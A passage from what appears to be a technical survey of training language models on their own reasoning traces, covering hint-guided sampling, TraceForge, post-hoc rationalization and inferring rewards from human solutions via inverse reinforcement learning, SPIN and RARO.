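With ten samples per round, the expected variety halves about every seven rounds. A method the language model uses 5% of the time has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples, and in this simple model a method that disappears never comes back. The loss is equally likely whether the rare method is a mistake or the only correct approach. This is a simple case of *model collapse*, the gradual loss of variety and quality when models train on the output of earlier models.

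The calculation suggests that the danger is greatest when each round has few samples, the samples replace the original data, and no filter favours correct ones. Keeping human solutions in the training set brings rare methods back in every round. The experiments described earlier fit this pattern, although none tested all three conditions. Gulcehre and colleagues added unfiltered samples to human translations and found no harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a Mistral model only on another Mistral model's solutions, and it did worse than the model that generated them. Chaudhry's Qwen model, trained on samples filtered for correct answers, did not get worse over three rounds.

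### Own traces written with a human solution in view

Wu, Li and colleagues used partial human solutions to obtain traces for problems their model usually failed. They took 4,428 Olympiad-level problems with human solutions and sampled 16 answers to each from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For problems it solved less than a quarter of the time, they gave the model the first 80% of the sentences in the human solution and had it write its own solution from the beginning. These excerpts usually left out the final answer. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct solutions it had written with or without this help, and then applied DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

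With 64 attempts per problem, the model solved 68.6% of the full set without hints and 70.8% with them, a net gain of about 100 problems. Wu, Li and colleagues emphasise that 5.9% of the problems were solved only with the hints. But another 3.6% were solved only without them, so some of the 5.9% may be due to luck in sampling. About a quarter of the set remained unsolved either way. Some human solutions used mathematics that the model couldn't follow, and the automatic checker may have rejected some correct proofs.

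The table gives the results in per cent. The first column of figures shows pass@64 on the training problems before reinforcement learning, and the other columns show accuracy afterwards.

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Training problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 67.1 | 60.5 | 39.8 |
| Own correct traces | 70.2 | 68.3 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
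| Own correct traces, with and without hints | 72.5 | 70.0 | 61.6 | 40.3 |

The set that included hinted traces did best on every test, but it beat unaided traces by only 0.8 to 2 points, which is weak evidence on tests this small (BeyondAIME has 100 problems). When reinforcement learning used 16 samples per problem instead of 64, the model trained only on unaided traces did better on AIME 2025, with 57.8% against 56.7%. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions gave much worse results both before and after reinforcement learning.

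### Starting from a person's first steps

Qu and colleagues gave the hints during reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning on hinted traces beforehand. For each of their 256 hard problems, they gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct beginnings of different lengths from a human solution and chose the shortest one from which it reached the right answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random beginning shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained the model on equal numbers of problems with and without these beginnings. They rewarded only what the model itself wrote and never trained it to reproduce the human text.

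The table compares this method, POPE, with others that used the same hard problems. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns report single attempts.

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
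| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on human beginnings with the model's own correct endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

The model was trained on the same hard problems, so the first two columns may partly reflect memorization. The gains on AIME and HMMT are better evidence of general improvement, though they amount to only about one and two problems, respectively. POPE helped most when the training set also contained 1,000 easier problems. The model then solved 14.0% of the hard problems on single attempts with hints and 2.2% without them.

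The experiment in the last row used the same human beginnings as POPE, but as text for the model to imitate, and accuracy on AIME fell by 10 points. Wu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on entire traces that it had written itself, without such a drop in accuracy. This suggests that human text can help as part of the prompt even when it is harmful as a training target. However, the two fine-tuning experiments used different problems, and POPE also used a different training algorithm from the experiment in the last row.

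A short hint can help a great deal because the probabilities of finding each part of a solution multiply. If a model has a 1% chance of finding the first half of a solution and a 1% chance of then finding the second, it needs about 10,000 attempts to find both, but only about 100 if it is given the first half. *QuestA* (2025), which puts part of a solution in the prompt as a hint, makes a similar argument formally. In its simplified setting, a suitable hint reduces the number of samples needed to roughly the square root of the original number.

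Other methods adjust the hint during training. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) changes how much of the target solution the model sees. *Max Out GRPO Signal* gives longer hints for harder problems to keep the model's success rate near a target, and gradually shortens the hints until the model gets none. A middling success rate is useful because a reward of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and this is highest at p = 1/2.

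Hints can also come from models. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) uses the beginnings of correct traces from earlier training runs or earlier models. This avoids having to find those solutions again, but a person or model must already have solved each problem.

### TraceForge: a new trace for a teacher's answer

*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) applies the idea to teachers that give answers but hide their reasoning. It uses a *generator*, which writes a trace for a given answer, and a *critic*, which judges whether a trace looks genuine. Both learn from traces by Qwen3.8-Max, a large model in the same family as the target model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The resulting traces are not self-generated, because a related model writes them.

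Training proceeds in three stages:

1. The generator sees 10,000 of Qwen3.8-Max's conversations with the reasoning removed and learns to restore it from the context and the answer.
2. The critic learns to tell a genuine trace from a generated one, using 10,000 pairs.
3. In five rounds, the generator writes 5,000 new traces per round. Those that the critic recognises as generated become negative examples for the generator, and those that fool it become training data for the critic.

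The generator can then write a trace for an answer by a different teacher, and the critic picks the best of four candidates. An independent judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-SOL, rated how likely the traces were to be genuine. Real Qwen traces averaged 0.66, generated ones 0.68, and those chosen by the critic 0.82. The chosen traces may have scored higher than real ones because the critic favours traces that exaggerate the family's style. Nothing in the process checks whether the reasoning is correct.

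Wang tested the method by training the target model on 5,000 programming examples with traces and answers from different sources. The examples came from work by Anthropic's Fable 5, whose own reasoning was available for comparison. TraceInversion is an earlier method of writing traces for known answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on two programming tests at the end of training.

| Trace by | Answer by | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
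|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | 64.63 | 52.38 |
| TraceForge | Fable 5 | 68.29 | 59.52 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 46.95 | 24.60 |
| TraceInversion | GPT-6.1-SOL | 3.66 | 6.61 |
| TraceForge | GPT-6.1-SOL | 59.15 | 60.05 |

The first two rows differ only in their traces, and Wang suggests that TraceForge's work better because their style is familiar to the target model. TraceForge's lead on HumanEval+ is only six problems out of 164, from a single training run. The model trained on Fable 5's traces was ahead by 10 points on that benchmark at one checkpoint and behind by 34 at another. On MBPP+, TraceForge led at every checkpoint. Wang reports no scores for the target model before training, and the paper advertises a service that sells such traces, so independent replication would be valuable.

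Style alone can't explain the results, because Qwen3.8-Max's own traces are in the family's style and did far worse. Wang attributes this to Fable 5 being the stronger teacher. But Wang also paired TraceForge's traces with new answers written by Qwen3.8-Max, and says this version performed about as well as the one with Fable 5's answers. If so, the weakness was in Qwen3.8-Max's traces, not its answers. TraceForge's traces may have been better because the generator had seen Fable 5's answers and could build their content into the reasoning.

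### Finding an answer or justifying it

A model that can see the answer may write a trace that justifies the answer without showing how to find it. In the earlier factoring problem, a model that knows the factors of 6x² + 7x − 20 are 3x − 4 and 2x + 5 can multiply them out and confirm the result. Every step is correct and the trace passes the filter, but it doesn't help a model that has to find the factors. The same objection applies to STaR's rationalization.

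Seeing the answer need not cause this problem in principle. For a question Q, an answer A and a trace R, Bayes' theorem gives

P(R | Q, A) = P(R | Q) · P(A | Q, R) / P(A | Q)

Among the traces a model would write without the answer, the right-hand side gives more weight to those that lead to it. A model that sampled exactly from this distribution would produce the same traces as one that sampled without the answer and kept only the successes, but it would make no failed attempts. A model given the answer in its prompt instead writes the kind of text that usually follows a question and its answer, which is often an explanation.

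In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how strongly the answer influences the writing of a trace. At each token, they compare the model's uncertainty about the next token with and without the answer in the prompt. They call the average reduction in uncertainty *trajectory anchoring*, and it is high when the answer guides the model throughout. They also count how many of the answer's distinctive words appear in the trace.

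Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced the overlap in words, from 41.9 to 40.2 on the paper's scale, but raised trajectory anchoring from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues suggest that the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it. Their method has the model first write an outline of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio" without the number, and then a full trace that follows the outline. This lowered trajectory anchoring to 33.3, even though the model could still see the answer.

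The effect on training is less clear. Qwen3-8B solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 problems before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary traces written with the answer in view, and 40.0% after training on traces based on outlines. Peng and colleagues take the drop as evidence that traces written with the answer in view teach harmful habits, but they also note that the training questions came from general chats and contained little comparable mathematics. They report no AIME score for a model trained on the same questions with traces written without the answer, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the effect of seeing the answer.

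They did make that comparison on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests. Training on traces written without the answer gave a score of 45.2, while ordinary traces written with it gave 44.0 and those based on outlines gave 48.2. With a different teacher, the scores were 37.8, 35.4 and 39.6, in the same order. Showing the teacher the answer lowered the score by only one or two points for ordinary traces, and outline-based traces gave slightly higher scores than traces written without the answer. A larger model wrote all of these traces, so the results may differ when the target model writes its own.

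The most direct test of partial solutions as hints is whether the model can solve the same problems once the hint is gone. POPE passed this test on its training problems. To find out what this success depended on, Qu and colleagues tried a version in which they told the model to continue from the human beginning without repeating or rephrasing any of it. The model then solved more problems with the hint but fewer without it. With the original instruction, it often restated the human steps in its own words, and its later unaided solutions reused some of those ideas.

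## What a reward inferred from human solutions would contain

In reward inference, a developer uses human solutions to estimate what their writers were trying to achieve, instead of training a model to copy them. The developer then expresses that goal as a reward and trains the model to earn it through reinforcement learning. In principle, this avoids much of the trouble seen in the fine-tuning experiments, because the model could earn the reward in its own words. But the estimate depends on an assumption about how people choose what to write, and the same experiments give reasons to doubt that assumption.

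### From solutions back to a reward

The usual assumption is that a person who faces a given question writes trace y with probability

p_human(y) = exp(β · R(y)) / Z

Here R is the person's reward, and Z is the sum of exp(β · R) over all possible traces, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β describes how reliably the person follows the reward. At β = 0 every trace is equally likely, and at a very high β the person almost always writes the best one. Taking logarithms for two traces and subtracting gives

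β · [R(y₁) − R(y₂)] = log p_human(y₁) − log p_human(y₂)

If people write a certain correct solution 19 times as often as a certain wrong one, the inferred reward for the correct one is higher by log 19, or 2.94 (with β set to 1). The calculation can recover only differences in reward, because adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this model to study taxi drivers. They tracked 25 cabs in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks and described each route by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. The reward was a weighted sum of these features, and they chose the weights that made the observed routes most probable. On held-out trips, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72.4% for a prediction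 based on travel time alone.

With the best-fitting weights, the model's predicted routes have the same average features as the drivers' routes. Ziebart and colleagues point out that nobody can recover the drivers' exact weights, since many rewards, including zero everywhere, make the same routes optimal. But if the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a learner that matches the drivers' average features earns the same average reward as they do, whatever the weights are.

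The choice of features therefore determines which properties of human reasoning traces the model has to match. If correctness is the only feature, the model has to match people's accuracy, but its traces can take any form. Adding length as a feature means its traces also have to match the length of human ones.

Applying this model to worked solutions assumes that the person and the language model choose among the same traces and need the same effort to produce them, that the person's wording reflects the goal, and that the inferred reward still holds for traces unlike the demonstrations.

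### Different choices at different costs

Suppose a person values trace y at G(y) for reaching some goal, but writing it takes effort c(y). The probability of y is then proportional to exp(β · [G(y) − c(y)]). The inferred reward is therefore G − c, and the two terms can't be separated by this calculation.

If two solutions are equally correct and people write the short one nine times as often, the inferred reward for the short one is higher by log 9, or about 2.2. People may write the short one more often only because writing out algebra is tedious. A model trained on this reward would learn to leave out algebra that it could write with little effort. It might also get worse at mathematics, because a model often can't reach the answer without writing out steps that a person can do mentally.

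The available choices differ as well. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. An observer who assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The error is in the formula's Z, which sums over options the person never considered.

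Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in small grid worlds, where a robot infers a reward from a person's route. In one simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at a square marked as the goal, although another route would have avoided the lava altogether. The robot assumed the person had considered and rejected that route, so its estimate of the reward was badly wrong. In a larger set of random trials, the typical error didn't affect the robot's performance. The robot did worst when the person's choices lacked the best option and included options the robot didn't know about.

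Mathematical solutions seem to fit that worst case well. A practised writer can produce the one-line factorisation in the earlier example, but a weak model can't. The model can produce a trace with real false starts, which is hardly possible for someone who writes up a problem after solving it. The former competitors who tried to document their thinking show how hard it is to produce such a trace on purpose. A method that assumes people considered traces with failed attempts and rejected them will infer that failed attempts are bad.

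More demonstrations won't show which reward a person is pursuing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's limits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. For example, a person who never checks their answers may want correct answers but be in a hurry, may be perfectly rational and place no value on checking, or may want wrong answers and consistently do the opposite of what would produce them.

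Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out the last one, even though it sounds absurd. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the reversed description is hardly any longer than the original. Another very short description gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A realistic account of human biases would need far more detail, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. This last step is an argument rather than a proof, because nobody can define "realistic" precisely.

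They conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they fall short of it. In mathematics, it is easy to assume that the solver wants the right answer. But a developer who assumes this has put correctness into the reward by hand, and then needs the demonstrations only to infer what else belongs in the reward.

### Wording that serves no goal

Some features of human solutions don't reflect the writer's aims. A reward fitted to GSM8K would favour the double angle brackets around its calculator notes, and one fitted to MATH would favour boxed answers, which help a grading program but don't improve the mathematics. Much of the phrasing also comes only from the writers' habits.

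One possible remedy is to have a model rewrite the human solutions in a standard style before inferring the reward. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how well language models grade real students' work, suggests that this would remove only part of the difference between human and machine reasoning. The researchers rewrote 72 solutions that the grading model had misgraded by at least two points, standardizing the format but keeping the logic. The grader was still off by at least two points on 88.9% of them and gave exactly the right mark on only 2.8%.

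The researchers also measured the likelihood a model assigned to students' wrong steps. The average was 0.110 before rewriting and 0.060 after, compared with 0.327 for wrong steps produced by language models. Rewriting therefore made the students' errors look even less like machine errors. Correct solutions by experts may behave differently from students' mistakes, but the result makes it doubtful that rewording would remove everything except the goal. Useful reasoning, omitted steps and habits of thought could all remain, and the inferred reward would assign value to all of them.

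### Traces unlike the demonstrations

During reinforcement learning, the model writes traces that aren't in the human dataset, and the reward has to score those too. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that the standard methods for inferring a reward can't guarantee, in general, that it will score them correctly. If actions have different effects than they did during the demonstrations, the inferred reward may recommend different behaviour from the true reward, even if the method's assumptions about how the demonstrator chose actions were exactly right.

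In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large the error in an inferred reward can be. On their scale, 0 means two rewards rank all ways of behaving identically, and 1 is the largest possible distance. An arbitrarily small mistake about how the environment works, or about how much the demonstrator discounts later rewards, can produce a distance of 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal.

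Both mistakes matter less for written solutions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats writing as an environment whose rules are fully known, because choosing a token simply adds it to the text, and it scores whole texts without discounting. But Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour, and that result does apply to written solutions. Two people may behave almost identically and have nearly opposite rewards. In the simplest case, both are close to indifferent, and one writes the correct solution 50.1% of the time while the other does so 49.9% of the time.

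These are worst cases over all possible rewards. People who write reference solutions care a lot about correctness, so the theorem doesn't show that the error will be large for them. Skalse and Abate also think that restricting the set of candidate rewards may avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward is among them.

However, restrictions that work for robots may not work for text. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best behaviour as the true reward across a range of environments. To find such a reward, the method lets it depend only on the current state, not on the action. A robot's state might be its position, but a language model's state is the whole text so far, so even a restricted reward could depend on every detail of the wording.

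A reward inferred from human solutions would probably give a very low score to long reasoning traces in which the model writes "wait", drops an approach and starts again, because people rarely do this in published solutions. Yet fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on QwQ's long traces, which are full of such restarts, raised its score 14 points above what fine-tuning on its own short solutions achieved.

### The log-ratio reward

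The formula at the start of the section treats every string of tokens as an equally natural starting point. Nearly all strings are gibberish, so the reward would mostly describe what English looks like. A method for language models can instead start from the model's own distribution and assume that the reward shifts it towards what people write:

p_human(y) = p_model(y) · exp(β · R(y)) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

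β · R(y) = log p_human(y) − log p_model(y) + log Z

For a given question, log Z is the same for every trace, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Dropping it and setting β to 1 leaves the *log-ratio reward*:

r(y) = log p_human(y) − log p_model(y)

Training a classifier to distinguish human traces from the model's leads to the same reward. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes this approach, training a reward to separate an expert's traces from the model's. If the classifier sees equal numbers of human and model traces, the correct probability that trace y is human is p_human(y) / [p_human(y) + p_model(y)], and r(y) is the logarithm of the corresponding odds. With either method, a trace gets a high reward if people write it more often than the model does, whatever the reason.

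Suppose each solution is either correct or wrong and either terse or long, and correctness is independent of length. Human solutions are correct 95% of the time and terse 90% of the time. The model's solutions are correct 50% of the time and terse 10% of the time.

| Solution | Share of human solutions | Share of model solutions | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, terse | 85.5% | 5% | 2.84 |
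| Wrong, terse | 4.5% | 5% | −0.11 |
| Correct, long | 9.5% | 45% | −1.56 |
| Wrong, long | 0.5% | 45% | −4.50 |

Correctness raises the reward by 2.94 and terseness raises it by 4.39, because human and model solutions differ more in length than in accuracy. A wrong terse solution therefore scores higher than a correct long one, even though the people in the example write correct long solutions about twice as often as wrong terse ones. Subtracting the model's log probability causes this reversal, because the model already writes many long solutions and few terse ones.

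Using log p_human alone would give the right order here, but it would fail on real text because every extra token lowers a text's probability. At an average perplexity of 4, ten more tokens lower the reward by about 14 points, far more than correctness raises it in the example.

Real data may be even more lopsided than the example. In Chandra and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2-2B's starting loss per token was 0.29 higher on human MATH solutions than on the teacher's correct traces, but only 0.02 higher on traces in which every step was wrong. Over 100 tokens, the log p_model part of the reward would therefore score a human solution 29 points above a correct machine-written trace, and a wrong trace 2 points above the correct one. The log p_human part might correct this, but only with a good estimate of how often people write nonsense in a machine's style, and human solutions provide almost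 no data on that.

Skalse and Abate describe this kind of error in general terms. They examined the common assumption of *Boltzmann rationality*, under which people take an action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its long-term value. If people take the best action most often but don't follow this formula, the inferred reward still identifies the best behaviour. But it ranks the other behaviours correctly only if the value of β is the assumption's only mistake. In the example, too, the solution with the highest reward is a good one, and the error is in the order of the solutions below it, which a model depends on if it can't write the best one.

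### When the wrong ranking does harm

There is a good reply to the example. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, and with the right penalty it doesn't simply look for the highest reward. It multiplies the probability of each trace by the exponential of its reward:

p_model(y) · exp(r(y)) = p_model(y) · p_human(y) / p_model(y) = p_human(y)

The result is exactly the human distribution, which is 95% correct. The correct terse solution rises from 5% to 85.5%. The wrong terse solution scores higher than the correct long one, but both become less common. The correct long solution scores low only because the model writes such solutions more often than people do, so its low score isn't an error in this calculation.

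The log-ratio reward is safe for the purpose it was derived for if the estimate is accurate and the model at least occasionally writes every kind of solution that people write, but problems arise when it is used for other purposes.

One is ranking. Suppose the model writes several solutions to a question and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. With 4 samples, the chosen solution is correct 80% of the time. With 16, this falls to 75%, because a larger batch more often contains a wrong terse solution that scores higher than the correct long ones. Accuracy rises again only when the batch is also likely to contain a correct terse solution, and reaches 96% with 64 samples. A simple answer check would find a correct solution 94% of the time with 4 samples and practically always with 16.

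Another is to use the reward for a different model, or to optimise it further than the derivation allows. Suppose a smaller model is also terse 10% of the time, but depends on its written steps. Its long solutions are correct 60% of the time and its terse ones never, so 54% of its solutions are correct overall. The next table shows the percentage of correct solutions if a developer multiplies each trace's probability by exp(k · r(y)), where r is still the reward from the original model. Setting k to 1 follows the derivation, and a higher k means a weaker penalty for moving away from the model. The last column uses only the correctness part of the reward, without the length part.

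| k | Original model | Smaller model | Smaller model, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| 1 | 95.0 | 54.8 | 95.7 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 22.9 | 99.8 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 6.5 | 100.0 |

Optimising further doesn't make the original model less accurate, because it can be terse and correct at the same time. It does make the model terser than people are, with 99.9% of its solutions terse at k = 2. The same demonstrations and formula that give the original model a useful reward harm the smaller model, which can't write correct terse solutions. The reward pushes it towards wrong terse ones, and its accuracy collapses.

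This failure depends on assuming that the smaller model never gets a terse solution right. If 1% of its terse solutions were correct, its accuracy would be 58% at k = 1 and 80% at k = 2, because the calculation would include those rare solutions and increase their share. In real training, correct terse solutions would make up one sample in a thousand, so a training run might seldom include one.

### Could the model keep its own words?

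The fine-tuning experiments support two opposite expectations about reward inference. The optimistic one is that the model need not reproduce human text, because a reward only has to score solutions. In the last column of the table, the smaller model becomes 95.7% correct at k = 1 and still writes long solutions most of the time. POPE also supports this expectation, since Qwen3-4B-Instruct benefited from human first steps in its prompt but did worse when it had to imitate them. The pessimistic expectation is that the inferred reward will include the style of human solutions, so reinforcement learning will bring back the unfamiliar wording that made SFT on them work poorly.

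Swamy and colleagues prove that if the reward can express exactly what the model can express, learning a reward and then optimising it gives the same result as fitting the model to the data directly. They also prove a related result for SPIN, a method that trains a model to favour human demonstrations over its own samples. The expected update of a variant of SPIN is identical to that of SFT, because the extra term from the model's own samples averages to zero, just as the update from training on unfiltered samples does. Learning a very flexible reward can therefore amount to doing SFT with extra computation.

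In practice, learning a reward first and then training the model on it often works better than training on the data directly. Swamy and colleagues found this when they trained models to summarise posts from human preferences, even with the same data and optimisation method. They tested several explanations and favoured the one that judging an output is simpler than producing it. For example, checking that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall is simpler than choosing the right direction at every junction. A reward model much smaller than the summarising model selected summaries about as well as a larger one. If a simple reward fits the data, it may capture the goal and leave out most of the wording.

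For human solutions, though, the simplest reward that fits the data may be the wrong one. When the data contrast human solutions with model solutions, the author's style can reveal which text is treated as better. It didn't in the preference data, where people compared summaries from a variety of models. In the four-solution example, a classifier that uses only length identifies the author 90% of the time, and one that uses only correctness does so 72.5% of the time. Using both raises accuracy only to 90.25%, and checking algebra is much harder to learn than counting tokens.

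The skeptical expectation therefore seems better founded when the reward is learned by distinguishing people's solutions from the model's. Comparing people's correct solutions with their wrong ones would remove most of the effect of their shared style, but someone would first have to identify the wrong ones.

### The missing filter

Most gains from self-generated traces depended on that kind of judgement. The answer filter in STaR, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and ReST-EM is a reward that the researchers knew in advance, and it doesn't depend on style. The gains show that a model can improve by training on its own traces when researchers already have a suitable reward, but not that they could have inferred that reward from human solutions.

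The closest evidence on a learned reward comes from ReST's experiments on machine translation, where later rounds kept raising the reward without a matching improvement in human ratings. This happened even though the reward model had learned from direct judgements of quality, which are more informative than demonstrations alone.

A developer who has a reliable filter has little reason to infer a reward. Inferring one would be most useful for tasks without such a filter, such as giving advice or writing an essay, and methods such as the one in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) therefore learn from expert answers. But on these tasks it is also hardest to notice when a reward favours the expert's style over the quality of the answer. Researchers can check for this in mathematics by hiding the reference answers while they infer a reward from human solutions, then using those answers to test whether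 the reward ranks correct solutions above wrong ones, including correct solutions written in the model's own style.

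## Experiments that infer a reward from demonstrated reasoning

Since 2024, several groups have inferred a reward from demonstrations and then used that reward to train a language model on its own samples. Most report better results than SFT on the same demonstrations. These methods usually include a *critic*, a model that learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the target model's output. A critic that compares whole texts can succeed by recognising style alone. To prevent this, researchers have shown the critic only final answers, put both styles on each side of the comparison, or compared the target model with a copy of itself that has read the demonstration.

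### Early methods that compare whole responses

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN. In each round, the current model p_t writes a response y′ to a prompt that already has a demonstrated response y. A new copy of the model then trains to reduce

loss = log(1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(y′)])), where r(y) = λ · [log p_new(y) − log p_t(y)]

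The implicit reward r measures how much more probable a text is under the new copy than under the old one. The loss falls as the demonstration's reward rises above that of the model's own response. When a round starts, the two copies are identical, and the expected update points in the same direction as SFT's. The methods diverge later in the round. SPIN gives a pair a weight of 1/(1 + eᵈ) when the demonstration's reward exceeds the response's by d, so pairs it already separates well affect the update less.

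Chen and colleagues prove that a perfect update would produce

p_new(y) ∝ p_t(y) · [p_data(y) / p_t(y)]^(1/λ)

where p_data is the distribution of the demonstrations. Any trait that is more common in the demonstrations becomes more common in the model, whether or not it has anything to do with quality. If the demonstrations are terse 90% of the time and the model 10%, a perfect update with λ = 2 makes the model terse 50% of the time after one round and 75% after two. SPIN has no guard against this, because its stated goal is to match the demonstrations.

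The experiments began with a Mistral-7B model already trained on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues. Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrated responses as human, but OpenAI's models produced the dialogues, so the demonstrations are teacher-generated. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over several rounds, with the largest gain (2.66 points) in the first. Further SFT on the same data added less than one point.

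One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to separate style from substance. The prompt is a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The demonstration opens with a disclaimer about lacking current data, then names buses. Before SPIN, the model gave precise percentages that were probably made up. After one round, it also opened with a disclaimer about lacking recent data, and it gave no percentages. The model may have learned to acknowledge when it lacks information, or it may have picked up a stock phrase.

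*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li et al., 2024) presents two methods, one with an explicit reward model and another that closely resembles SPIN. It compares reward learning with SFT using a prompt that has three equally likely responses, one of which appears in the data. SFT that fits the data perfectly raises that response's probability to 100%. Under reward learning, if the reward can't exceed R and a penalty of strength β keeps the model near its starting point, the probability rises only to e^(R/β) / (2 + e^(R/β)). With R/β = 2, that is 79%, and the other two responses keep about 11% each.

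Li, Li and colleagues also trained models on only the preferred responses from human preference data. On test pairs, the reward-based methods made the preferred response more likely than the rejected one, while SFT did the opposite. Both responses in a pair come from the same dataset, so this is better evidence that the reward captured quality than a comparison between demonstrations and the model's own output would be. The gain on general benchmarks was small, from 59.47% to 61.03% in the result they highlight.

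In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that SFT is a special case of an inverse reinforcement-learning method, and they recover a reward for each token by comparing the SFT model with a baseline. Reinforcement learning with this reward produced models that followed instructions better than the SFT models did. But the reward comes from a model that has learned to imitate the demonstrations, so there is no obvious way to exclude their style from the reward.

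### One round with a critic that sees only answers

*Escaping the Verifier* introduces RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), in which the critic never sees the target model's reasoning. A single language model plays both roles, with different prompts. One task is to make 24 from four numbers, such as 19, 11, 48 and 6. A round goes as follows:

1. The model writes 16 attempts at the problem, each with its reasoning and a final expression.
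2. The training program removes the reasoning and pairs each expression with the expert's expression for the same numbers.
3. The critic reasons about the pair, then picks the expression it believes is the expert's or declares a tie.
4. The critic earns 1 for the right choice, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for the wrong choice. The target model earns 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, 0.6 for a tie and 0 if the critic picks correctly.
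5. GRPO updates the shared parameters, making both the judgements and the attempts that earned more than average more likely.

In the next round, the critic trains against a slightly better target model. Half of its training pairs come from earlier rounds, because otherwise the target model can cycle through old strategies that the critic has stopped detecting.

The tie option matters when both answers are equally good. A critic that guesses then earns 0.5 on average, so it does better to declare a tie, which gives the target model a steady 0.6. Choosing an answer earns the critic more than declaring a tie only when it is more than 55% sure.

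The table compares RARO with SFT on the same expert answers and with reinforcement learning that uses a known answer check. The poetry figures are the percentage of poems that GPT-5, as judge, preferred to the expert's. All other figures are percentage accuracy.

| Task and size of Qwen2.5 model | Author of the demonstrations | Untrained | SFT | RARO | Known answer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
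| Make 24, 1.5B | GPT-5 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | reference answers only | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | reference answers only | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | reference answers only | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | published poets | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

The SFT baseline trains the model to give the expert's answer with no reasoning, as the baselines in the STaR experiments did, so RARO's lead doesn't show that it would beat SFT on written-out solutions. In a second baseline, the target model wrote its own rationale for each expert answer and then trained on it. This baseline reached 48.6% on DeepMath at 7 billion parameters, nine points below RARO.

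The arithmetic puzzle gives the most encouraging result. GPT-5's demonstrations contained only finished expressions, yet the target model learned to try and reject combinations until it found one that worked. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it solved 61.3% of the puzzles, while the SFT model stayed at 40.7% regardless of the limit. A reward on the final answer can teach a search that is missing from the demonstrations because it doesn't restrict how the model reaches that answer.

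That freedom also means that nothing penalises bad reasoning. In a sample trace for the puzzle above, the model reaches 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24 on its twentieth attempt. Before that, it calls 36 and 50 "too low", although both exceed 24, and tries one failed combination three times. Hiding the reasoning from the critic removes one way for style to influence its judgement, but it also lets through correct answers reached by bad reasoning, as an answer filter does.

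### How much does the critic have to infer?

On DeepMath, the expert's answer is the reference answer. If the target model gives the same answer, the critic can't tell the two apart and should declare a tie. If the answers differ, the critic can try to work out which is right. The resulting reward is close to an ordinary answer filter, except that the critic has to learn to judge correctness. Short answers vary little in style, although a habit such as writing 0.5 instead of 1/2 could still reveal which answer is the expert's.

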